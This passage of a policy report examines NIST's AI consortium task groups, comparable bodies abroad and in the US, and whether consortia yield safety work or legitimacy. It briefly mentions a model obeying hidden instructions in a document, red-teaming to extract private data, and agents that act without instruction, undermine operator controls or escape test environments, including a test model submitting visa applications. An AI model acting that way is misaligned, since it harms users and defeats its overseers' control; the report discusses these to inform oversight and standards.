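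The list does not show whether the missing third left in protest. A member that disliked the loss of "AI safety" would look the same on it as one whose only participant had changed jobs or whose legal department had missed the email. Politics does not clearly explain the pattern, since companies disappeared from the list at nearly the same rate as nonprofits. The amendment may simply have made 280 organizations decide, after more than a year of hearing very little, whether membership was still worth the paperwork.

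## The six task groups of 2026

NIST expected the members that signed the 2026 amendment to begin work in earnest that August, in six task groups. NIST describes each group in a sentence or two, but several support programs and drafts with a longer public history. NIST seems to have added at least one more group by October.

To see how the tasks differ, suppose a city buys a chatbot to answer residents' questions about parking permits. The city wants to know whether the answers are right, what happens when real residents use the chatbot, and what to tell the public about it.

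### The TEVV zero draft

The AI TEVV Zero Draft Task Group is supposed to provide tools for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. It takes its name from a pilot project that NIST began in March 2025. People had repeatedly told the agency that AI standards were needed quickly but also required expertise from people who rarely sit on standards committees. NIST considers it especially hard to meet both needs at once, because wider consultation usually takes longer.

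The planned TEVV text is a general framework for organizing tests, and NIST has said the text will not focus on specific methods. Under such a standard, the city might have to write down its requirement before testing (say, that 90 percent of answers about permits are correct), choose a test that fits it, and state what the test cannot show. The standard would not provide the test questions or specify whether 90 percent is good enough.

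A framework like this is easier to agree on and should outlast any particular test. But a vendor could set itself an easy requirement and still follow the framework faithfully. *C TEC Comment Zero Draft TEVV* (Richards, 2025), written on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, commended NIST's process as thoughtful and inclusive.

### How a zero draft reaches a standards body

NIST began with four possible topics: documentation, TEVV, terms for the parts of AI systems, and technical measures against the risks of synthetic content. It chose the first two after public feedback and adjusted their scope to avoid overlap with existing standards projects. For each topic it publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full draft and revises it. Then it submits the revised draft to a private standards body as a proposal for a new project.

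| Step | Documentation | TEVV |
|---|---|---|
| Outline | 12 September 2025, with comments until 17 October | 2025, with comments that September |
| First full draft | July 2026, with comments until 16 September | None by the end of July 2026 |
| Submission to a standards body | Still to come | Still to come |

Digital Policy Alert is the source for the dates of the documentation outline.

NIST loses control of a zero draft once it submits the text to a standards body. The body can decline the proposal, and NIST expects the text to change even if the body accepts it. At the International Organization for Standardization, for example, national members vote on whether to start a project, and a committee then works through further drafts. A zero draft can therefore save a committee the time it would spend writing a first draft, but not the time it spends arguing over the text. After 16 months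 NIST had one full draft and one outline, so the pilot has not yet shown that it makes the whole process faster.

The consortium is one of several sources of advice for these drafts. *AI Standards Zero Drafts*, a set of slides by Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, also lists email, listening sessions run by outside organizations, and a working group that coordinates AI standards policy among federal agencies. Anyone can email comments, which become part of the public record, unlike suggestions made in a task group. NIST has said it may acknowledge significant contributions in the final documents, which would give outsiders a way to see whether the group mattered.

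### Documentation cards

The AI Documentation Cards Task Group is supposed to provide templates for documenting datasets, models, whole systems and tests. A documentation card is a short, structured description for people who did not build the thing it describes. Google researchers proposed model cards in 2019, and other researchers have proposed datasheets and "nutrition labels" for datasets. With some typical fields filled in, the cards for the city's chatbot might look like this:

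| Card | What it records |
|---|---|
| Dataset | 4,000 emails to the permit office, 2022–2025; names removed; 96 percent in English |
| Model | A commercial language model, March 2026 version, further trained on the emails; not intended for legal advice |
| System | The model plus a search tool for the city's published rules; passes appeals to staff; keeps conversations for 90 days |
| Test | 300 questions in English, written by permit staff in April 2026; 279 correct (93 percent); requirement was 90 percent |

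A city councilor who read these cards could see that the chatbot met its requirement, but also that nobody had tested it in Spanish and that the emails contained little Spanish. She would still have to trust that whoever filled in the cards did so accurately.

NIST's most closely related text is *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), the first zero draft to reach full length. It covers datasets and models and lists fields that a public document should or could contain. According to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026), the draft also covers common tradeoffs, and NIST hopes it will help organizations that cannot afford to develop their own templates. NIST may still use comments that arrived after the September deadline when it takes part in later standardization work. It does not seem to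 have published a revised draft yet.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2025) welcomed the earlier outline's exceptions for security, privacy and proprietary information. Some are necessary, since the city should not publish residents' emails. But a developer could also use them to avoid saying where its training data came from, which is often what outsiders most want to know.

The Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that NIST had left whole systems out of the draft's scope, arguing that many of the most significant risks come from the way components interact, according to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*. This criticism seems right. If the city raised its permit fees and nobody updated the rules that the chatbot searches, the dataset and model cards would still be accurate, but residents would get the wrong price.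 The task group's mandate covers systems as well as tests, so its members could write the templates that the zero draft lacks.

### Annotation for ARIA

The Annotation for AI Risks & Validity Task Group supports a NIST program called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), which began in 2024. ARIA looks at what happens when people use an AI system as well as at how the underlying model scores. It has three levels of testing, which would work roughly as follows for the city's chatbot:

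1. In model testing, testers send it prepared questions and check whether it does what its maker claims.
2. In red-teaming, testers try to make it break its rules, for instance by getting it to reveal another resident's address.
3. In field testing, ordinary people use it for ordinary purposes under realistic conditions.

Field testing can reveal problems that nobody thought to write a question about. Some residents might believe that the chatbot had granted them a permit when it had only explained how to apply. But residents' conversations are unscripted and have no answer key, so human annotators have to read and label them, for example as misleading or not misleading.

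The labels are useful only if different annotators would apply them in much the same way. Suppose two annotators read the same 200 conversations. They agree that 30 are misleading and 140 are not. The first labels another 10 misleading that the second does not, and the second labels another 20 misleading that the first does not. They therefore agree on 170 of the 200, or 85 percent.

That figure is flattering because most conversations are fine, so two people labeling at random would often agree. The first annotator calls 20 percent of the conversations misleading and the second 25 percent. By chance alone they would agree on 0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75 = 65 percent. A common statistic, Cohen's kappa, measures how much of the remaining distance they covered:

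(0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) ≈ 0.57

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With a kappa of 0.57, the city would probably want clearer instructions for its annotators before it trusted an estimate of how often the chatbot misleads people.

Agreement also does not guarantee validity, the other half of the group's name. Both annotators might accept a polite and accurate answer to a question the resident had not asked. A software engineer could easily miss that the chatbot never mentions the rules for disabled drivers, while someone from a disability organization might notice. The consortium's mixed membership is therefore an advantage for this task.

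NIST wants the group to support a "science-based tool kit" for use with ARIA. It does not seem to have published any part of the kit since August.

### Evaluation and measurement methods

The AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods Task Group is supposed to identify and rank the gaps, barriers and open questions in the science of evaluating AI. It would produce a research agenda rather than a test. The ranking is the more valuable part, because a lack of ranking helped exhaust the smart grid panel.

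Two recent NIST documents illustrate the questions, although neither came from the group. *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* (Jamison, 2026) describes a NIST report on statistical models that distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is how well an AI model does on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions.

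If a model answers the same 100 questions many times and always gets the same 70 right, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 70 percent, with no uncertainty. The estimate of its generalized accuracy still has the sampling error of any 100-question test. Running the test again does not reduce that error, because it comes from which questions the testers happened to choose.

NIST recommends considering a family of statistical models that can estimate this uncertainty more precisely and show which questions are unusually hard. It warns that they work only when the analyst specifies them correctly.

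The other document, a draft guide to automated benchmarks, shows the limits of what NIST has covered. *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (Smith, 2026) reports that such benchmarks suit tasks that are structured, verifiable and stable over time. They work less well when the task is subjective or changing, or when a person takes part. Many of the uses that members care about, including the city's chatbot, are at least partly of this harder kind, so the group could sensibly start with them.

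It could also look at sequestered test data, meaning data kept from the people who build the models. In July 2026 NIST launched a testbed program that evaluates models with such data, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST had long tested face recognition this way.

### BENGAL

The group on Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) works with the intelligence research agency IARPA to let analysts use large language models with confidence. NIST lists four weaknesses for it to work on, which might look like this in an analyst's office:

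- **Misinformation:** a model summarizes a planted rumor as if it were an established fact.
- **Leakage of sensitive information:** a model that has read a restricted report includes a detail from it in a summary for someone who is not allowed to see it.
- **Flawed reasoning:** three articles repeat a claim from a single source, and a model treats them as three independent confirmations.
- **Susceptibility to attack:** a document contains hidden instructions, and a model follows them by leaving a name out of its summary.

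NIST wants "scalable solutions", which rules out having an expert reread every source, since that would use up the time the model saved.

Misinformation is a surprising item on this list because the White House wanted the subject removed from the AI RMF, as NIST (2026) reminded its outside advisers in March. The word probably remains because the program's name and aims came from IARPA, and because protecting analysts from foreign rumors is less divisive than having social networks decide which posts are false.

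A newspaper or a hospital would benefit from solutions to the same four problems, but NIST does not seem to have published anything from the group. If the agency treats BENGAL as national security research, even other members may learn little.

### Chemical and biological security

NIST asks the restarted chemical and biological group only to share insights on new ways to measure and evaluate AI that are relevant to chemical and biological security. This modest task may suit a subject where members cannot safely exchange the most important material.

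The most relevant new NIST text is *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (NIST SP 2400-801), released in draft on 24 November 2026 with comments open until 22 February 2027. NIST announced it as a request for comment from CAISSI, not from the consortium. The chemical and biological group may have contributed, since uplift is central to its subject. But CAISSI could have drawn on NIST's own 2025 draft on misuse, which discusses at length the extra risk a model adds.

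Uplift is expensive to measure because people differ so much. Suppose 60 beginners attempt a harmless laboratory task, 30 with an AI model and 30 with only a search engine. Twelve of the first group succeed and six of the second, or 40 percent against 20. The measured uplift is 20 percentage points, but its standard error is

√(0.4 × 0.6/30 + 0.2 × 0.8/30) ≈ 0.115,

or about 11.5 points. A 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −3 to 43 points, so the result is compatible with a model that doesn't help at all and with one that helps enormously.

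Halving the margin of error takes four times as many participants. With 240 participants and the same success rates, the interval would run from about 9 to 31 points, which is enough to conclude that the model helps. Few organizations can recruit and supervise 240 beginners in a laboratory, but five university members could each take 48 if they agreed on the task and the marking beforehand. This would be a good use of the consortium, and it would not require access to classified information.

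### Task Group 8

NIST told members in July that it expected the consortium's activities to broaden, and they soon did. In October, NIST, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency released ten voluntary practices for developers of the most advanced models. They apply when an AI agent acts without instruction during training or evaluation and undermines the controls its operator has set. The practices include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behavior, confirming that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notifying the government.

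CAISI developed the practices with the two other agencies, but ExecutiveGov reported that members of the consortium's Task Group 8, which covers agent capabilities, monitoring and containment, gave feedback. This seems to be the first published account to link a named consortium group to a finished NIST text. The feedback could have been anything from a few corrections to a rewritten section, and nobody has published a draft that would show how much the group changed.

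Task Group 8's start date is uncertain. In November, MeriTalk reported that NIST "plans to convene" the group, citing the agency's road map on AI incidents, but the group's members had reportedly given their feedback a month earlier. The road map also includes plans for a document of voluntary principles on agents that exceed their task during training and evaluation, which seems very similar to the practices released in October. NIST therefore probably wrote the road map before October and published it late. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), the report containing the road map covers a workshop held on 14 May.

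The road map describes the intended participants as organizations that develop or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks. That would exclude most of the consortium's members, but a small group of developers and evaluators who have seen such incidents may give more useful advice than 187 institutions could. Because this group is numbered eight, there is presumably a seventh, but NIST does not seem to have described one publicly.

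### Compared with the five earlier groups

| Working group from 2024 | Closest equivalent in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | None; documentation cards and ARIA cover parts of it |
| Synthetic content | None |
| Capability evaluations | Evaluation and measurement methods; chemical and biological security |
| Red-teaming | None; BENGAL works on attacks, and ARIA includes red-teaming |
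| Safety and security | None among the original six; Task Group 8 for agents that escape control |

Synthetic content is the topic most clearly dropped from the task groups. NIST still lists technical measures for it among the topics it might revisit if the Zero Drafts project continues, so a standard could still follow, but no group is known to be working on one. NIST also has not publicly assigned any group to finish the guidelines on misuse, which remain a draft. None of the six new mandates mentions the AI RMF.

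The new subjects are a TEVV standard, documentation, and the reliability of language models for intelligence work. They are closer to NIST's traditional strengths than the 2024 mandates were, and members can make progress on them without access to an unreleased model.

FedScoop described the consortium's new purpose as continuing a trend away from safety. That description fits the language and the six original mandates, except the one on chemical and biological security. Task Group 8 fits it less well, because AI agents that bypass human controls are among the most serious concerns in AI safety, and none of the five earlier mandates mentioned containment. The administration seems willing to work on the subject as incident response and security.

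The earlier groups worked toward dates in Biden's executive order. NIST has not published deadlines for the new groups, and its road map on incidents sets none. Members therefore have more time, but it will be harder to tell whether a group is working slowly or has stopped.

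## Similar bodies in other countries and elsewhere in the US government

NIST's consortium has many members, no legal power over them, and no testing tool. Other government efforts are organized differently. Singapore set up a foundation to maintain free testing software, and the European Commission had independent experts write a code of practice to go with a binding law. In September 2026, the White House asked only six companies for promises.

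### Singapore's testing software

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which regulates and promotes the country's technology sector, released an AI testing kit called AI Verify in 2022. In June 2023 it published the kit's code and created the AI Verify Foundation, a nonprofit it wholly owns, to maintain the code. More than 60 organizations initially joined as general members. A few premier members, including Google, IBM and Microsoft, help set the foundation's direction, a formal role that no company has in NIST's consortium.

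AI Verify combines software tests with questions about how a company manages its system. For example, a bank that uses a model to approve loans could run it on past records of 1,000 men and 1,000 women who repaid their loans. If the model would have approved 800 of the men and 700 of the women, the test result is a gap of 10 percentage points. The bank also answers questions such as who reviews rejected applications, and gets a report it can show to customers. IMDA does not set a pass mark, so the bank has to decide whether a 10-point gap is acceptable. The bank can run the test on its own computers without sending customers' records to anyone.

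Singapore's first AI testing kit, AI Verify, came out about six months before ChatGPT and could test only models that sort things into categories or predict a number. In 2024 the AI Verify Foundation added Project Moonshot, a second kit with benchmarks and red-teaming tools for language models. In 2025 it ran a pilot in which 16 specialist firms tested generative AI systems that 17 organizations were using. The participants found that they could rarely rely on ready-made test data, and that using one language model to grade another takes a lot of care. The foundation published these lessons about three months after announcing the pilot.

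It is hard to tell how widely companies use the kits, because anyone can download them without telling the foundation. It is also unclear whether the foundation would survive a change of government, because the same party has governed Singapore since 1959.

### The European code of practice

In the European Union, the AI Act of 2024 requires companies that provide general-purpose AI models to document them and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning severe harms that could spread widely. The Act required the European Commission's AI Office to help draw up a code of practice by 2 May 2025 to show companies how to meet these duties.

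Nearly 1,000 participants joined the first meeting on 30 September 2024, including model developers, companies that build on their models, academics, copyright holders and advocacy groups. The AI Office divided them into four working groups. Independent experts chaired the groups and wrote the text, which they published in three drafts for comment. Participants who objected to a sentence in the November draft could therefore check whether the chairs had changed it in the December draft. Members of NIST's consortium have no comparable way to show the public whether NIST followed their advice.

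Some participants still had more access than others. The chairs held separate workshops with model providers, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which tracks lobbying, complained that this gave the companies too much influence. In the third draft, the chairs also removed large-scale discrimination from the list of risks that developers must always assess. The final list has four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. Even with a thousand participants and a different political climate, this process also gave less weight to discrimination, although European companies have duties on that subject under other laws.

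The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks late. Its safety and security chapter sets much more definite duties than any NIST guideline. Signatories must usually have outside evaluators test their most capable models, and must send the AI Office a report on a model's risks by the time they release the model. They must also make an initial report within two days of learning that a model was involved in a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

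Signing the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, and about two dozen companies had signed by the beginning of August 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta must still comply with the AI Act and show its compliance by other means. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, whereas the most NIST can do to a consortium member is end its membership.

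### South Korea and China

South Korea's consortium is the closest foreign equivalent of the American one. South Korea opened its AI Safety Institute on 27 November 2024, and 24 organizations signed a memorandum to work with it, including the internet company Naver, the telecommunications company KT, and leading universities. The memorandum provides for joint research, and there is no sign that members have to submit their models for testing. The consortium does not seem to have published a major text under its own name.

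President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law six days after South Korea's AI safety institute opened, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April. During the crisis, in December 2024, the National Assembly passed an AI law that allows the science ministry to run a safety institute. The institute continued under Yoon's successor, Lee Jae-myung, who came from the opposing party. A memorandum alone might also have survived the change of government, but the new government inherited an institute with a basis in law, which Congress never gave the US institute.

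China's AI Industry Alliance dates from 2017. A research institute under the industry ministry runs it, and its members include companies, universities and other research institutes. In December 2024, 17 companies signed its safety commitments, among them Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models, protect data and infrastructure, be more transparent, and study the risks of the most advanced systems. American companies had made similar promises to the Biden administration in 2023. The alliance does not seem to publish regular checks on whether each company keeps its promises.

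China's binding rules come from the government rather than the alliance. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow government regulations, and many must pass a security assessment before launch. Under technical guidance from 2024, testers put at least 1,000 questions to a model, and at least 90 percent of its answers must be acceptable. Members of NIST's consortium would struggle to agree on such a pass mark. But the test mainly covers unacceptable content, such as calls to overthrow the state and discrimination, so a model that is good at hacking could still pass. The alliance's commitments cover more of the dangers that concern frontier developers but have no equivalent test.

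### The Homeland Security board

Unlike NIST, the US Department of Homeland Security kept the membership of its AI Safety and Security Board small. Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas announced the board, which Biden's executive order had called for, in April 2024 and appointed 22 members. They included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and Nvidia, the heads of an airline and an oil company, the governor of Maryland, and several civil rights leaders. Mayorkas said he had deliberately left out social media companies, so neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Elon Musk had a seat.

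In November 2024, less than seven months after the board's launch, the department published a framework it had developed with the board for using AI in critical infrastructure. The framework is voluntary and divides responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and governments. For example, a power company should tell the public how it uses AI, and the developer of its model should test for dangerous capabilities.

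The board was disbanded two months later. On 20 January 2025 Trump revoked the order that had created it, and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees. NIST's consortium survived partly because its members had signed contracts under a statute, whereas a new secretary could dismiss the board's advisers by memo. The board probably also had few defenders in the new administration. Its closure removed the people who might have revised its framework or asked operators whether they had followed it.

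### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train or deploy frontier models:

1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including risks of hacking and of biological or chemical misuse.
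2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from all of them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. The text leaves open the possibility of turning the measures into law later.

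The order of the layers makes sense. If an AI agent gets out of its test environment and the monitoring software misses it, the internal team might discover the failure. If the team's managers play it down, the auditor can tell the board. But everyone in this chain works for the company or is paid by it. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) pointed out that it has no stated penalty. Companies also appear free to choose their own evaluators and keep the findings private.

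The accord resembles the voluntary commitments that Biden obtained from 15 companies in 2023 and that Apple joined in July 2024 (White House, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions and Receives Additional Major Voluntary Commitment*, 2024). All but one of the six companies in the accord, SpaceXAI, had made those earlier commitments. Microsoft and Amazon had also made them but are not part of the accord. The accord is narrower than the commitments, but it adds an auditor and a role for the board of directors, so outsiders can ask more specific questions.

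The first dates came two months later. Officials met the six companies on 3 December and published a set of milestones, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
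| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls; aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance |

These are real commitments, and outsiders will at least be able to check whether each company announces a process. The order is a little odd, though, because the auditor is due a month before the minimum standards. The White House also described the standards as internal, so each company may write its own. One developer could then require a person to approve every use of the internet by an AI agent in training, while another could require only a weekly review of the logs. An auditor might find that both companies meet their own standards, even though the second could take days to notice an agent's escape.

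### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to follow up the accord. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* lists its four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who is in charge
- Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
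- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency

None of them comes from the Department of Commerce, which includes NIST. Companies are not members of the Force, but it plans to consult them, consumer groups and civil liberties advocates.

The Force adopted its charter on 15 October. Its 120-day term would end on 12 February 2027 unless Trump extends it. Its first decision was to commission a report from the president's science advisers on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Officials did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

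The most practical part of the Force's work may be incident reporting. Michael is responsible for creating a system for laboratories to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The first case to come before the Force involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Afterwards the Force's leaders warned companies that delayed notification "will not be tolerated". In related work, Task Group 8 of NIST's consortium commented on practices that include notifying the government. NIST could help define which incidents companies should report, and the Force could receive the reports.

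The warning is only slightly more enforceable than the accord. Clayton said that the FTC or the Justice Department would deal with any wrongdoing, according to CNA's *US's AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (2026). Either agency would need an existing law to enforce, and the most relevant is probably the FTC's ban on deceptive business practices. The FTC could plausibly act if a company told customers that an independent auditor had approved its controls when no auditor had looked at them. It would have a much weaker case against a company that hired a lenient auditor, and it might have no case against one that made no public claims.

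By early December the Force had an organization, a commissioned report and the accord's first dates, but it does not seem to have published the risk report or the reporting system. That is reasonable progress for two months. Its success will depend on whether somebody takes over the work in February.

### The proposal for a self-regulatory organization

In July 2026 the administration was weighing a more permanent body, an independent regulator that would vet AI models with input from industry, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). It would be modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organization that oversees American brokers. Three days later, three policy researchers, including Elham Tabassi, NIST's former chief AI adviser, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design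 an AI Regulator* that industry and government might soon agree on such a body. They argued that its early design choices would decide whether it worked.

The companies then went ahead separately. On 15 September, OpenAI said it was working on a standards body with Anthropic and Google (The Straits Times, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*, 2026). Later that month, people familiar with the plan said the three companies would set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027 (The Information, *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*). They plan to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (Stan, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, 2026). It does not seem to have launched by early December.

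The comparison with FINRA is misleading if the new body has no government oversight. Federal law requires most firms that deal in securities with the public to join FINRA, which can inspect, fine and expel them. Expulsion can put a broker out of business. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. A developer expelled from the AI body could still release its next model. The companies could still write useful standards together, but the body would be closer to the existing Frontier Model Forum than to FINRA.

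Vinh Nguyen, formerly the National Security Agency's chief AI officer, still thinks a self-regulatory organization could be effective. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* (2026), he predicted that Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, would implicitly approve the six companies forming one, though no such policy had been announced. He argued that nobody would trust the companies if they alone defined safety, so he proposed adding hospitals and banks that use AI, government laboratories, and public interest groups as members. If the organization rejected their advice, these members could say so publicly or take the matter to a government overseer, rights that members of NIST's consortium don't have.

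Graham Steele is more skeptical. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework* (Steele, 2026), he accepts a narrow role for self-regulatory organizations but argues from the history of finance that they cannot replace public oversight. Both positions depend on a government that is able to intervene, and they differ mainly on whether self-regulation should start before the government has that power. Starting early would give companies some practice checking one another, but it could also give Congress an excuse to do nothing.

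### How they compare with NIST's consortium

| Body | Who convenes it | Who takes part | What participants owe | Main results | Change of government or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's consortium | NIST | About 187 listed institutions, which NIST selects | $1,000 a year and reasonable efforts | No major guidelines in its own name | Survived with a new agenda |
| AI Verify Foundation | Singapore's IMDA | Organizations that apply | No duty to test their products | Two testing kits and a pilot report | Not tested |
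| South Korean consortium | AI Safety Institute | 24 organizations at launch | Joint research under a memorandum | No major text in its own name | The institute survived a change of president |
| EU code of practice | European Commission | Nearly 1,000 in drafting; model providers can sign | Signatories follow the code | Code of July 2025 | A change would not remove the duties in the Act |
| AI Industry Alliance | Institute under China's industry ministry | Companies and research bodies | Voluntary promises by 17 companies | Safety commitments of December 2024 | No change of government |
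| Homeland Security board | Homeland Security secretary | 22 appointed members | Advice | Framework of November 2024 | Ended in January 2025 |
| White House accord | The president | Six companies | Controls, audits and board oversight, with no stated penalty | The accord and its first deadlines | Not tested |
| Super Intelligence Force | The president | Government officials, who consult others | Not applicable | Risk report commissioned | Term ends in February 2027 unless extended |

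Legal backing seems to make the biggest difference to what participants will accept. Companies signed a European code with reporting deadlines because they had to comply with the AI Act and the code was the clearest way to do so. A company that rejects the White House accord risks only bad publicity and angering the president. The law also gave people a reason to fight over the code's text, so the drafters needed three drafts and missed their deadline. NIST's consortium has had less open conflict, perhaps because less depended on its work.

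A statute takes longer to change than an executive order, which a president can revoke in a day. Some American states now have AI safety statutes. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. If the accord's auditors are in place by then, they may do the audits Illinois requires, and the voluntary promise would have given companies a head start.

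Small groups are faster. The board and the accord's signatories each produced something definite within months. A small group can also discuss sensitive matters, as the six companies did in December when they talked to officials about recent AI discoveries that affect cryptography. The drawback is that the convener decides whose problems get attention. Mayorkas gave seats to civil rights leaders but not to social media companies, while Trump invited Meta and no civil rights group. Smaller developers can also lose out. When the White House discussed testing rules with the largest AI companies in August 2026 and kept the rules private, smaller ones complained, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*. NIST's consortium is slow and its results are hard to trace, but a small company or a library can join it.

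Membership matters less when a tool is shared, because a bank in Brazil can run Singapore's software without joining anything. Outsiders can also find faults in it. If a researcher shows that one of Moonshot's benchmarks marks correct answers as wrong, the foundation can fix the code, and anyone can check the correction. People outside NIST's consortium cannot check advice given in a private meeting this way. However, public tools suit some subjects better than others. Singapore can publish a test for unequal loan approvals, but nobody could safely publish the answer key to a test on nerve agents. Of the consortium's current projects, the documentation cards and the annotation kit for ARIA would be the easiest to turn into public tools.

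## Do such consortia produce safety work or mainly legitimacy?

NIST's consortium might matter because its members produce methods, data or guidance that would not otherwise exist and that somebody uses. It might also matter for the legitimacy it provides, if joining improves members' reputations and officials can say they consulted hundreds of organizations, whatever the consortium produces.

The consortium could provide both safety work and legitimacy, but the public record fits legitimacy better. If it mainly produced safety work, outsiders should be able to find a result, trace it to the members and name someone who uses it, whereas a consortium that mainly provided legitimacy should generate plenty of publicity about joining and little about results. Members announced that they had joined but gave few specifics, and all four major documents of 2024 and 2025 would very likely exist without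 them. After more than a year of near silence, NIST still cited the size of the membership to its advisers.

But members are not allowed to announce results before NIST does, so the public record would look much the same even if they had given good advice in private. There is better evidence from other consortia, especially SEMATECH, the US chip makers' consortium.

### What members can offer NIST

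Public defenses of the AI consortium come mostly from NIST, the White House and consortium members. The best independent arguments concern other partnerships, but some of them also apply to the AI consortium.

A consortium can give NIST access to people who use the technology. *Collaborative R&D*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, describes a small sample of cooperative research and development agreements (CRADAs) between a nuclear weapons laboratory and private firms. All the firms valued the laboratory's expertise and equipment, but many of its staff knew little about the needs of commercial users, and projects far from the laboratory's usual work often went worse. NIST has a similar gap because it does not run hospitals or sell chatbots. NIST can also learn about users' needs from comment letters, but a hospital engineer in a task group can answer a follow-up question the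 same day.

Members can also agree on shared terms and methods. SEMATECH's members, which owned about 80 percent of US chip-making capacity, developed common ways to evaluate new equipment, so suppliers did not have to customize it for each buyer. One member said this would not have happened if the companies had acted alone, according to *Lessons Learned From SEMATECH* (1992), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. Poster, Postek and colleagues (2022), in *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*, credit SEMATECH with changing the industry's opinion of measurement from "no value added" to "if we cannot measure it, we cannot make it". Several of them work at NIST, so they are not neutral about consortia.

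The argument that the consortium gives NIST a channel to standards bodies is weaker. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) identifies a joint committee of two international standards organizations, ISO and IEC, as the most established body for AI standards. The committee has published texts on terminology, risk management and the robustness of neural networks, but it works slowly in a field that changes quickly. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) points out that ISO and IEC guidelines also keep legal compliance out of standards. A standard could therefore explain how to test hiring software, but not whether the software complies with anti-discrimination law.

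The consortium is cheap. If each of the 187 listed institutions contributes four hours of a researcher's time a month at $100 an hour, the total is about $900,000 a year. SEMATECH's annual budget was more than 200 times that. Even a few good corrections to a widely used guideline could justify the cost, though NIST would still have to show that members made them.

### What economists learned from SEMATECH

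Fourteen US chip companies formed SEMATECH in August 1987, after Japanese firms had taken much of their market. The Defense Department paid just under half of its budget of roughly $200 million a year. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. Members also sent engineers to SEMATECH's facility in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months, and these engineers made up about 220 of its 400 technical staff.

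The best-known study, Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), considers two reasons why companies might join. Under the "commitment" hypothesis, members agree to pay for research that helps the whole industry, which each would otherwise leave to its rivals, so their R&D spending should rise. Under the "sharing" hypothesis, members stop duplicating one another's research, so their spending should fall. Irwin and Klenow argue that only commitment would justify a subsidy, because companies already have a private reason to share.

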